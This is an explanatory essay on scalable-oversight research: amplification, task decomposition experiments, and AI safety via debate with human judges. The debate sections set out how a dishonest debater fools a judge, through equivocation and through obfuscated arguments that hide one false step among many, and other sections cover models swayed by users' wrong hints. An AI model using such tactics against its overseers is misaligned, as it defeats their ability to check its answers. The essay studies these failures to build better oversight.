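The easiest of the five puzzles to follow by hand concerns permutations. A permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 64 sends each number to one of the 64, and no two numbers go to the same place. Applying the rule twice to x gives σ²(x), applying it three times gives σ³(x), and so on. The model receives a random permutation as a list of 64 facts and has to answer questions such as "What is σ¹³(5)?" for powers from 2 to 63. The program that stands in for the person knows two identities:

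σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, the program asks the model for σ⁶(5). Suppose the model answers 40. The program asks for σ⁶(40), and the model answers 17. The program then looks up σ(17) in the list of facts and finds 22. The question and the answer 22 go into the training set, and the model learns to give 22 without the steps in between. Once the model is good at 13th powers, the program can use it for 26th and 27th powers. Squares and cubes need only lookups, which are always correct, so the model has reliable answers to copy from the start.

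The highest powers, between 32 and 63, each depend on 16 answers about squares and cubes. If the model got 99 per cent of those answers right and made no other mistakes, it would get only about 85 per cent of the highest powers right. With 99.9 per cent right, it would get about 98 per cent. Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy fell only slightly with each level, which suggests that the model's answers on the lowest level were very nearly perfect.

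The second model, which learns to predict the program's decisions, needed 7,000 calls to the program for permutations. The other puzzles needed from 6,000 calls (evaluating a chain of assignments) to 24,000 (finding shortest paths). Ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples and was at best modestly faster. If a person had to supply the examples, needing fewer of them would matter far more than the doubled computation per question. But Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls, since predicting a person's decisions might itself take a good language model.

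The shortest-path puzzle shows that a subquestion need not be smaller than the original question. When the program is asked for the first step on the path from x to y, it asks the model the same question. It then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and checks that both are possible steps. If they are, it keeps the one that seems closer to y. The answer can improve from round to round because the program can check part of it.

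This experiment tested the worry that a model learning from a team of its own copies would drift or collapse, and the model did neither on these puzzles. The researchers built the teams from an average of recent versions of the model, because early trials suggested this made training more stable. The main limitation was that the researchers wrote the decomposition by hand. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", or on whether a model could learn the messy decompositions such tasks would need.

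### A tree of book summaries

Three years later, a team at OpenAI that Christiano managed with Jan Leike trained GPT-3 to summarise novels, a task that people are slow to judge (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). A person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one small summarising task. The team collected about 100,000 small judgments and demonstrations, and could have collected summaries of at most 2,000 whole books in the same amount of human time.

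GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so a fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book, usually after three rounds of combining. Its input also included earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it some context from the story so far. People wrote example summaries and then compared pairs of the model's attempts. The researchers trained a reward model on those comparisons and trained GPT-3 to score well on it. This method was close to the reward-based version of amplification that the 2018 experiments had left for later.

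For the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries scored 6 a little over 5 per cent of the time and 5 a little over 15 per cent. A 6 is similar to the average human-written summary, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

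Readers of the summaries complained most often that the model confused characters and credited actions to the wrong person. The summaries also often listed events and missed the point of the book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand for a dance, but the model reported a marriage proposal because the passage alone did not make the meaning clear. Wu and colleagues also worried that summaries would miss love or resentment that builds slowly, because each hint is too small to include in a chapter summary. Ought's judges had missed the warmth of a film review in much the same way. The model's errors are examples of the lost context that Wei Dai had predicted in 2018.

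The calls to the model were not as isolated as the tree of subtasks suggests, because GPT-3 had already been trained on a great deal of text. When the researchers gave it a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the names changed, it still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. They therefore used books published after its training data was collected for the final test.

### Training higher up the tree

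The team compared a model trained on the whole tree with one trained only on the tree's first branch, made up of the opening 10 to 13 passages and one summary of their summaries. The two did about equally well on whole books. On BookSum, a collection of books with reference summaries, the largest first-branch model scored 43.2 on a measure of word overlap and the largest whole-tree model scored 41.5. The last whole-tree model the team trained was noticeably worse than the one before it.

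Wu and colleagues suggested several possible explanations. The summaries fed to the upper levels were often confused, people agreed less about which output was better when the input made little sense, and the researchers had done little tuning of the largest models. None of this explained why more training made the last model worse, and they could not rule out a bug or bad luck. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the loop itself is unstable, as some critics expected.

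The way people judged the summaries also let errors through. Judges compared each summary with the text the model had been given, which above the lowest level meant other summaries, so a higher summary that faithfully repeated the mistaken marriage proposal would lose no marks. Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries on any single level. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors accumulating from level to level, which Christiano had warned about in 2016. They thought that letting the judges consult the original text might have helped, but GPT-3's short context window made that hard to arrange.

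The project also didn't distill the process into a single model that could summarize a whole book directly, because that would have required a much longer context window and saved little computation, most of which went into the 200 passages. Lost context was the clearest limit on quality, and splitting the book in a fixed way made it worse. Context windows have since grown so much that developers no longer have to split a novel to fit it into a model. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, and GPT-5 could accept 272,000 in 2025. People still need help judging the output, however.

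### Arithmetic with GPT-3

EleutherAI, a research group, tested decomposition on arithmetic problems that GPT-3 could seldom solve directly. In one test, the model rewrote an expression one operation at a time, keeping all the steps in its context, so that (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 became (9 + −2 × 7) × 6 and eventually −30. In the other test, each function called a simpler function twice, so the work branched. The model listed the calls it needed, answered them in separate queries and combined the results.

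| Depth | Nested sums, direct | Nested sums, step by step | Branching functions, direct | Branching functions, split up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.35% | 2.8% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.45% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Working in steps helped at every depth. EleutherAI also padded the prompt with blank spaces to give the model the same amount of extra computation without the steps. Accuracy fell slightly, so the benefit came from the steps rather than the extra computation.

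Accuracy on the nested sums fell faster than it would have if every level had been as reliable as the first. In that case, about 44 per cent of answers would have been right at depth 2 and 29 per cent at depth 3. Longer expressions seem to have made each step harder as well as adding steps. For example, unbalanced brackets and other formatting faults spoiled 4.5 per cent of the outputs at depth 1 and 46 per cent at depth 3. The branching scores need some caution, because EleutherAI's sample prompt for combining results contains mistakes, such as giving f(5) as 5 when its own definition of f yields 44.

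Both tests supplied a method for splitting the sum. On MathQA, a set of word problems, the model had to find the method itself. It scored between 21 and 22.5 per cent with or without worked solutions, while guessing would have scored 20 per cent. Later models do such arithmetic easily, so the scores are of historical interest, but they illustrate the error accumulation that Christiano had described, in a model too weak to recover from its own mistakes.

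### Ought's debugging loop

After Ought moved to building Elicit, its staff returned to decomposition, this time with models doing the subtasks and a developer deciding how to split the task. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) started with a two-step program for answering questions about a research paper. The first step found the most relevant paragraph, and the second had a language model answer from it. The developer ran the program on papers with known answers, used a viewer to trace each mistake to the step that caused it, changed that step and tried again.

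| Question about the paper | Test items | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments were there? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

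Most of the program's early mistakes came from reading too little of the papers. It wrongly reported 51 times that a paper didn't mention how well participants kept to their treatment, and each time its first step had picked a paragraph without the answer. When the developers supplied the right paragraphs and changed nothing else, accuracy on that question rose to 77 per cent.

The developers' most carefully reasoned decomposition helped very little. To find out whether a trial used a placebo, they had the model list the groups in the trial, describe each one, check whether any looked like a placebo group and assess whether participants could tell which group they were in. They combined this with a much cruder method, in which they asked the model about every paragraph and pooled the replies. Almost all the improvement came from the crude method. A list of keywords with no language model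 scored 94 per cent, though it could describe the placebo only 10 per cent of the time.

Reppert and colleagues also tried to restore lost context by adding explanations from earlier paragraphs in square brackets. They compared the results with the original program, but a fairer baseline is the program after they had improved its choice of paragraphs. Against that baseline, the added context raised accuracy on experiments from 55 to 65 per cent but lowered it on trial groups from 78 to 75 per cent and on adherence to treatment from 61 to 54 per cent. The added context evidently included distractions as well as the missing facts.

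The experiment resembles William Saunders's idea of a research team that works out in advance how to break questions down. Wei Dai had objected that such a team would have to foresee too much. The same procedure improved answers about language-processing papers, a field it had not been built for, though the developers gave it new worked examples from that field. This is modest evidence against the objection. But the work depended heavily on people, who wrote the reference answers, read the traces, designed the steps and wrote the prompts. The developers also wrote that "we always have access to the correct answer", which iterated amplification cannot assume. They left distillation, which would have made the many model calls cheaper, to future work.

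### The cost and the benefit of isolation

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) provides the clearest measurement of what workers lose when they see only their own subquestion. It compared several ways of having one model answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the second method, it reasons by writing subquestions and answering them, all in one text. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a fresh session, without seeing the original question. To determine whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, the model would be asked in separate sessions when each band formed, and would then compare the dates.

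| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed when a reasoning step was corrupted | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer after examples | 79.7% | – | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in isolation | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Writing the reasoning as subquestions reduced accuracy by almost nothing, but answering each subquestion in isolation reduced it by a further 3.8 percentage points. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without the rest of the problem, then repeated it instead of rewording it. The researchers had written their 14 example decompositions by hand, partly to prevent this.

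These figures cast doubt on the assumption that it is enough for several copies to do any better than one. A team of isolated copies scored 2.1 points higher than a single copy that answered at once, but 4.2 points lower than a single copy that reasoned aloud. If the model could already reason aloud, training it to imitate this team would have made it less accurate. The authors thought that training a model to decompose questions might improve the trade-off, but they only used prompts.

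Isolating the subquestions made the model's answers depend more on its written reasoning and made the model harder to mislead. In the corruption test, the researchers inserted a mistake into a reasoning step, had the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. An unchanged answer suggests that the written reasoning had little to do with it, so reading that reasoning would reveal little about how the model decided. The isolated version's answer changed more than three times as often as chain of thought's. When a user added a remark supporting a wrong answer, the workers answering the subquestions did not receive it. Subtracting the losses in the table leaves the isolated version at 72.6 per cent accuracy and chain of thought at 64.7.

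This small test showed both sides of the trade-off Saunders had described, in which giving workers more context makes them more competent but easier to corrupt. However, a user's casual hint is a very mild attack, and the test did not show how isolated copies would respond to an argument designed to spread from one worker to the next. Lost context was the main limitation, even though the hand-made examples had already removed some of the worst subquestions.

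### Models that write their own decompositions

In each of these experiments, people or their programs decided how to split the task, or at least showed the model how to do it. Newer models can do much of this themselves. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text outside the model, in a programming environment. The top model receives the text's length and a short extract. It writes code to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to further copies of a model, if necessary thousands of times in a loop. The results stay in the environment as variables until the top model answers. Unlike the upper levels of OpenAI's book tree, the top model can go back to the original text whenever a result looks wrong.

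The researchers tested GPT-5 as the top-level model, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini answering the sub-calls. One task used questions about code repositories, and another used questions about collections of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model has to classify nearly every entry in a long list by its meaning and total the results. OOLONG-Pairs uses questions that involve nearly every pair of entries. The amounts in the table are average costs per question, where the researchers reported them.

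| Method | Code | Documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Repeated summarising | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive method, no sub-calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
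| One level of sub-calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Two levels | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| Three levels | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

GPT-5 on its own scored zero only because the 1,000 documents did not fit in its context window. On the code and document tasks, most of the improvement came from letting the model search the text with code, since it did nearly as well without sub-calls. An ordinary coding agent matched it on those tasks. Sub-calls made a large difference on the two OOLONG tasks, which consist of many small judgments that a program can add up. More levels of sub-calls clearly helped only on the pairs task, which had just 20 questions. With another model, Qwen3-Coder, one level of sub-calls reduced accuracy on the code task from 66 to 56 per cent.

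The cost objection looks weaker here than it did in 2018. One level of sub-calls cost about three times as much as GPT-5 alone on OOLONG and twice as much on the pairs task. Both are well within Christiano's tenfold limit, even though nobody had distilled the result into a cheaper model. The cost was this low partly because a smaller model handled the sub-calls. Some runs cost much more than the average, which was $0.43 on OOLONG with a standard deviation of $0.85.

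The results also count against part of Wentworth's complaint that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work, because the model divided the task usefully without a person designing the divisions. But a long list of separate entries is about the easiest thing to divide. The laser project an engineer described in reply to Wentworth would be a much harder test, because a problem in one part may have its solution in another.

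*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, had less success in controlling the process. The models made redundant sub-calls, broke the required format, caused long delays and used huge numbers of tokens. In this setup the model has to judge when a question is worth splitting, whereas in the 2018 program rules determined when to stop. None of these failures involves lost context or a bad decomposition supplied by a person.

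Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, to imitate 1,000 successful or otherwise usable records of the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder decomposing tasks. The small model's scores in the same set-up rose by a median of 28 per cent. It learned how to split up a task and call on helpers, whereas the model in iterated amplification learns to give the team's answer without them. Because it learned from a model 60 times its size rather than from a team of its own copies, the experiment could not show whether a model can keep improving by learning from its own decompositions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues mention a 2022 project by Snell and others that came closer to iterated amplification, in which a model learned to reproduce answers it had first reached by decomposition.

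## Debates with human judges and the theory of hidden errors

In nearly all of these experiments with models, researchers could check the answers with some effort. Christiano designed iterated amplification for questions whose answers nobody can check. In 2019, he and several colleagues at OpenAI began to study that situation in experiments with people, using a related method called debate. In debate, two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge, who decides which said the most useful true things. The model trains by playing both sides, and the developers hope that honest arguments will win, so that the model learns to be honest.

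*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because each speaker attacks only the point that matters most.

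This short exchange draws on a large tree of possible arguments, much like the tree of questions in HCH. Beth Barnes, who ran many of the OpenAI experiments, explained on Filan's podcast AXRP that amplification imitates the tree piece by piece, while debaters follow a single path down it to something a person can check. Both methods need questions that split into parts a person can judge. Debate also needs lies to be harder to tell than to refute, since the judge trusts every branch that nobody attacked.

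### How far one path can reach

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory it takes to solve them, to estimate what debate could do. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Alice wins a debate about a statement q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

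Alice can win the debate if she has an opening argument x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further argument, and so on until the judge H accepts. With polynomially many rounds and perfect play, such debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single proposed solution can settle only problems in NP, which computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

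For example, there are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500. Bob asks her to divide the total between the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of her two figures must be wrong, so Bob picks a half with a wrong figure and asks her to divide it again. After about 20 divisions they disagree about one number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

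Bob wins only if he knows at every stage which half contains the mistake. The proof ensures this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called their results analogies and did not expect trainable models to reach all of PSPACE. Their one formal experiment did not test the assumption that the honest debater knows where the mistake is. Debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak classifier, which raised its accuracy from 59.4 per cent with six random pixels to 88.9 per cent. Both debaters could see the whole image, so the honest one always had the relevant facts.

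### Physics questions and lay judges

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the experiments of late 2019. People who understood physics debated short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a wrong one by any means. The team wanted judges who knew little physics to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

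The team deliberately set this target high. They had first planned to compare debate with simpler methods statistically, but decided that honesty needed a clear and systematic advantage. Debate was also easier to study with people than HCH was. Barnes pointed out that a tree with 30 questions needs 30 people who don't know each other's parts, while a debate needs two debaters and a judge.

The first debates had few rules and didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them and changed the subject. When the team made both sides focus on one claim at a time, the dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous words instead. In one debate, a debater argued that once the air trapped in an iceberg escaped, the iceberg's "displacement" would increase and water would spill over. The displacement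 of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make it spill, but that displacement doesn't increase. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which step his opponent attacked.

The team's remedy was cross-examination. With AI debaters, the developers can save a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy about the statement, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack. With human debaters, a teammate who had left the room read the debate up to the disputed statement and answered in the debater's place. In theory, cross-examination extended the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to the still larger class NEXP.

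Barnes and Christiano's next report, *Debate update* (2020), describes several more loopholes they found and the rule changes they made to close them.

| Dishonest tactic or flaw in the rules | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Avoiding questions about weak points | Each round ends with one disputed claim, which becomes the topic of the next |
| Making true claims that mislead when put together | Debaters may dispute which answer the claims support |
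| Changing what a word means | Cross-examination of an earlier copy |
| Returning to the same question for ever | Continuing a branch costs a debater part of the score |
| Claiming 99.99% when the right figure is 98%, which looks better 98 times in 100 | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, not for wins |
| Making two claims that can't both be true | Each probability assumes the debater's earlier claims are true |

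### One false step in a hundred

The remaining loophole was the obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can feasibly locate. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one is false, and the conclusion depends on all of them. The honest debater knows from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong, but doesn't know which step is false. He can say only that any particular step is 99 per cent likely to be true. The judge agrees, examines one step, and probably finds nothing wrong with it.

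Such arguments are surprisingly easy to write. Let F be a false statement that the dishonest debater wants to defend. He picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that seems about 50 per cent likely, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. A implies F.

The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. He then defends the first claim with another unsettled statement, B, by claiming that B implies A and that (B implies A) implies A. He defends the second claim in the same way with a statement C. Exactly one of the four new claims is false. After seven rounds there are 2⁷ = 128 claims, only one of which is false, and each looks more than 99 per cent likely to be true.

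If the judge checks k randomly chosen steps out of N, the chance of finding the only error is k/N. Ten checks would find the error in a 100-step argument 10% of the time, and 10,000 checks would find it in a million-step argument only 1% of the time. Ought's rule of rejecting an argument when its weakest step fails would not help, because no step looks weak.

The judge also can't just distrust long arguments. An honest debater may need 100 true steps to explain a correct answer, and the dishonest one can then say there must be a mistake somewhere, though he isn't sure where. A judge who checks only a few steps will see almost the same thing whether the argument is sound or contains a hidden mistake. Random checks work much better if the argument can survive a few mistakes. If a conclusion fails only when at least 20 of its 100 steps are false, ten random checks will expose a bad argument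 about 90 per cent of the time.

Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a fast test can prove composite without finding its prime factors. The dishonest debater chooses a suitable number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Anyone who could reliably tell which claim is false would be able to factor the number, and nobody has a practical way to do that. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real debate, because a judge could learn that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is composite. They were more worried about the physics questions. An experienced physicist may feel that an argument takes a messy approach to a problem but be unable to show a layperson why that matters.

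As far as the debaters could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. The evidence was a set of worked examples, not a measured failure rate, and when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes said this had not happened systematically. The honest arguments the debaters wrote for comparison also had problems. Two already had about 20 or 30 parts with much of the tree unexplored, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single part to favour the honest side.

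### The same error in an amplified team

Suppose H, the person in iterated amplification, splits a question into 100 subquestions. The copies of the model answer 99 correctly and give a plausible wrong answer to the other. H combines the answers without error but reaches a false conclusion, and the distillation step teaches the next model to repeat it. In the discussion under *Debate update*, Barnes described amplification's equivalent of an obfuscated argument as a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. It isn't always possible to tell such a decomposition from a good one without unpacking the whole tree of subquestions.

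Reliability amplification doesn't help much here, because copies that can't work out the answer may all give the same plausible reply. An HCH tree with enough layers would still find the flaw, because somebody in it would work through the faulty step. But the loop never runs that tree, so training could still produce a model that gives wrong answers even if factored cognition is true and the ideal tree is both capable and well-meaning.

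An amplified team has no opponent trying to deceive it, which is an advantage over debate. H might still choose a bad decomposition by accident, and a model rewarded for H's approval might learn to prefer decompositions whose faults are hard to see. Barnes planned a separate post about amplification, but a reader who later looked for it couldn't find it.

Barnes and Christiano believed the problem might be "an important quantitative limitation for both IDA and Debate". They had hoped that either method could verify any knowledge for which a human-readable argument exists, even one far too long to write out. They now expected that debaters with limited computing power could be trusted only on answers in the class MA, roughly those for which a model can write a complete proof that a checker with access to random numbers can verify. They concluded that many important decisions don't have arguments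 short or robust enough for this.

The researchers also turned to ways of trusting what a model has learned from data without proving each answer by debate, and thought that machine learning experiments or theoretical work would now be more useful than experiments with people. Barnes had stopped working on debate by the time of her 2021 interview. This change is better evidence that an obstacle held the work back than anything in the written objections, because the researchers gave that obstacle as their reason for changing direction. The evidence is weaker for amplification. A reader asked Barnes whether this problem was the main reason interest in amplification had declined, and the thread contains no answer.

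### Who had seen it coming

Barnes and Christiano credited Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 paper, and others with raising the general problem years earlier. Irving had seen that perfect play could require more computation than any debater has. Barnes and Christiano said their new discovery was that people can often create such situations in ordinary language and make them look like honest argument.

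Irving and colleagues came close to predicting this problem in 2018. They wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. They warned that developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too often, but might not notice when a debater should have done so and the opponent couldn't prove it. However, when they discussed a proof thousands of pages long, their example had Alice immediately name the lemma with the first mistake. They worried about whether the judge would understand her, not whether she could find the lemma. The 2019 experimenters named the difficulty directly, writing before the second round of work that the next problem to solve was arguments too big for either debater to understand.

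Yudkowsky's X-and-only-X problem also rests on the difference between making something that passes inspection and finding what is wrong with it, but it concerns hidden side effects rather than errors that even their author can't find. Wei Dai came closer to identifying the cause. He gave the example of a French translator who knows things she can use but can't put into words. Barnes and Christiano explain obfuscation in much the same way. Experts can often be 90 per cent sure of an answer without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check. Wei Dai expected restricted workers to perform badly, but he did not predict that their bad arguments would be indistinguishable from good ones. The builders, especially Irving, deserve most of the credit for that prediction.

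### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed the assumption of unlimited computing power with a scheme called doubly-efficient debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, explains the scheme using the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater, Alice, has instructions for finding studies, discarding any with clear flaws and combining the rest. She writes out every step, including her prediction of what a human expert would say about each study. The other debater, Bob, points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

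The judge needs only a constant number of human opinions, however long Alice's record is. The honest debater needs at most a logarithmic factor more computation than the original task, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power, so in this setting lying is harder than refuting a lie.

But this works only if Alice can write out the entire task in steps that a person could judge. A trained model may have learned shortcuts that take much longer to explain than to use. Suppose Alice reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person would take 1,000 smaller steps. The full record would have a million steps. Alice could avoid most of that work by writing out her own 1,000 steps, letting Bob choose one, and justifying only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But the original problem then returns, because Bob may know that one of the 1,000 steps is wrong without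 knowing which.

The 2024 post proposes a repair: Bob tests whether Alice can solve that kind of step at all. If she claims that certain ranges contain no factor of a huge number, Bob can multiply two large primes to make a similar number whose factors he knows, then ask a fresh copy of Alice the same question about it. But for some kinds of problem, Bob cannot feasibly make a convincing example with a known answer. The proposal also needs some assurance that failure on Bob's example is evidence about the original question, and nobody had worked out how to state that condition usefully.

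### Prover-estimator debate

The next attempt came in June 2025 from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, lists among its research. The new protocol no longer requires Bob to find the error. He only has to say how likely he thinks each claim is. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, set it out as follows:

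1. Alice, the prover, breaks her current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, if necessary on the assumption that the earlier ones are.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the process repeats.

In each round, the judge checks whether Bob's new estimates fit his earlier one. In round k, Alice gains an amount proportional to rᵏ if the estimates are inconsistent in the direction she predicted, and loses the same amount if they aren't. She gets nothing if she said the estimate was right. In the final round, the judge decides whether the last claim is true. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The number r is greater than 2, so each round counts for more than all the earlier ones together. With r = 10, for example, the first three rounds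 are worth 10, 100 and 1,000.

In the argument with one false step out of 100, Bob can give the first step a probability of 99/100. He gives the second 98/99 if the first is true, and continues in this way until he gives the last step 0 if all the others are true. The product of these estimates correctly gives the conclusion no chance of being true, although Bob doesn't know where the error is. To gain from her lie, Alice would have to predict which way one of his estimates is wrong, and she doesn't know where the error is either. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that Bob can efficiently find estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. Her predictions are then no better than chance, and her expected reward is close to zero.

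An honest Alice should earn a positive reward, but the proof of this needs a further assumption, stability. Small errors in the estimates for the subclaims must not be enough to reverse the main claim. Suppose all 100 steps are true and the conclusion needs every one. Bob can give each step a 95 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, and then put the conclusion at

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 per cent. He is badly wrong about the conclusion but never more than five points wrong about a step, so Alice has no large mistake to expose. A stable argument is more like a case with many independent witnesses, which survives doubts about a few of them. The three researchers prove that a stable version exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. They leave open how often important questions have such evidence, and whether a human judge can tell if it is independent.

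Without stability, the protocol still discourages lying, but an honest Alice may be unable to win, so the protocol is safe but sometimes useless. It also offers little direct protection to an amplified team, where nobody is rewarded for questioning the subanswers.

### Barnes's criticism and the replies

In a reply under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes said she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that rely on recursive decomposition. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. As she understood it, stability rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct.

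Irving agreed with Barnes. He had already written in his post that the work doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. He wanted more experiments with people, and thought that later tests of debate and similar methods had been too small or otherwise too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau asked Barnes why she thought so little should change. He argued that if people had believed that obfuscation lets liars win, a proof that it only makes some honest arguments unusable ought to matter to most of them. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of recognising honest arguments, since a judge can avoid deception by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original report.

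Both points seem right to me. Earlier recursive protocols let a liar force an honest opponent into an impossible search, and the new protocol doesn't. But Barnes and Christiano wanted to learn what a model knows even when the only available explanation is long and fragile, and the new protocol provides no guarantee for such explanations.

Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first was that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because they are hard to construct for most questions or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. Her own debaters might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. The second was that a future protocol might let judges tell when debaters understand a subject well enough to have found any error.

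Other readers asked about the protocol's assumptions. One asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two must have similar knowledge and computing power, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob can't defend against. Another asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as thinking pleasant claims are more likely to be true, which Irving called a big issue. Changes to the protocol might protect against some kinds of bias, but such errors can make the judge's standard wrong before the debate begins.

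### Tests with trained debaters

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages with multiple-choice questions. Both players started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, and larger commercial models judged the final claims. Training hardly changed the prover, whose average reward remained mostly negative, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. Runs with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters did not improve steadily either. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with its main claim, and the estimator's probabilities were all near 50 per cent, even though it could read the passage.

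Guan and Hou argue that incentives that favour honesty in theory don't automatically lead to honest behaviour in training. They call the failure structural and not a matter of scale, but they also list small models and limited computing power among its likely causes. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. They didn't build arguments with hidden flaws, and they say their result doesn't refute the protocol. Because their prover couldn't write a coherent argument, the experiment is a poor test of whether incoherent arguments can pass as good ones.

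Simpler forms of debate have done better. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested debates about code, logic and mathematics. Debate worked better than having a single model argue its case, but only when the judge, a weaker model, was above a certain level of ability.

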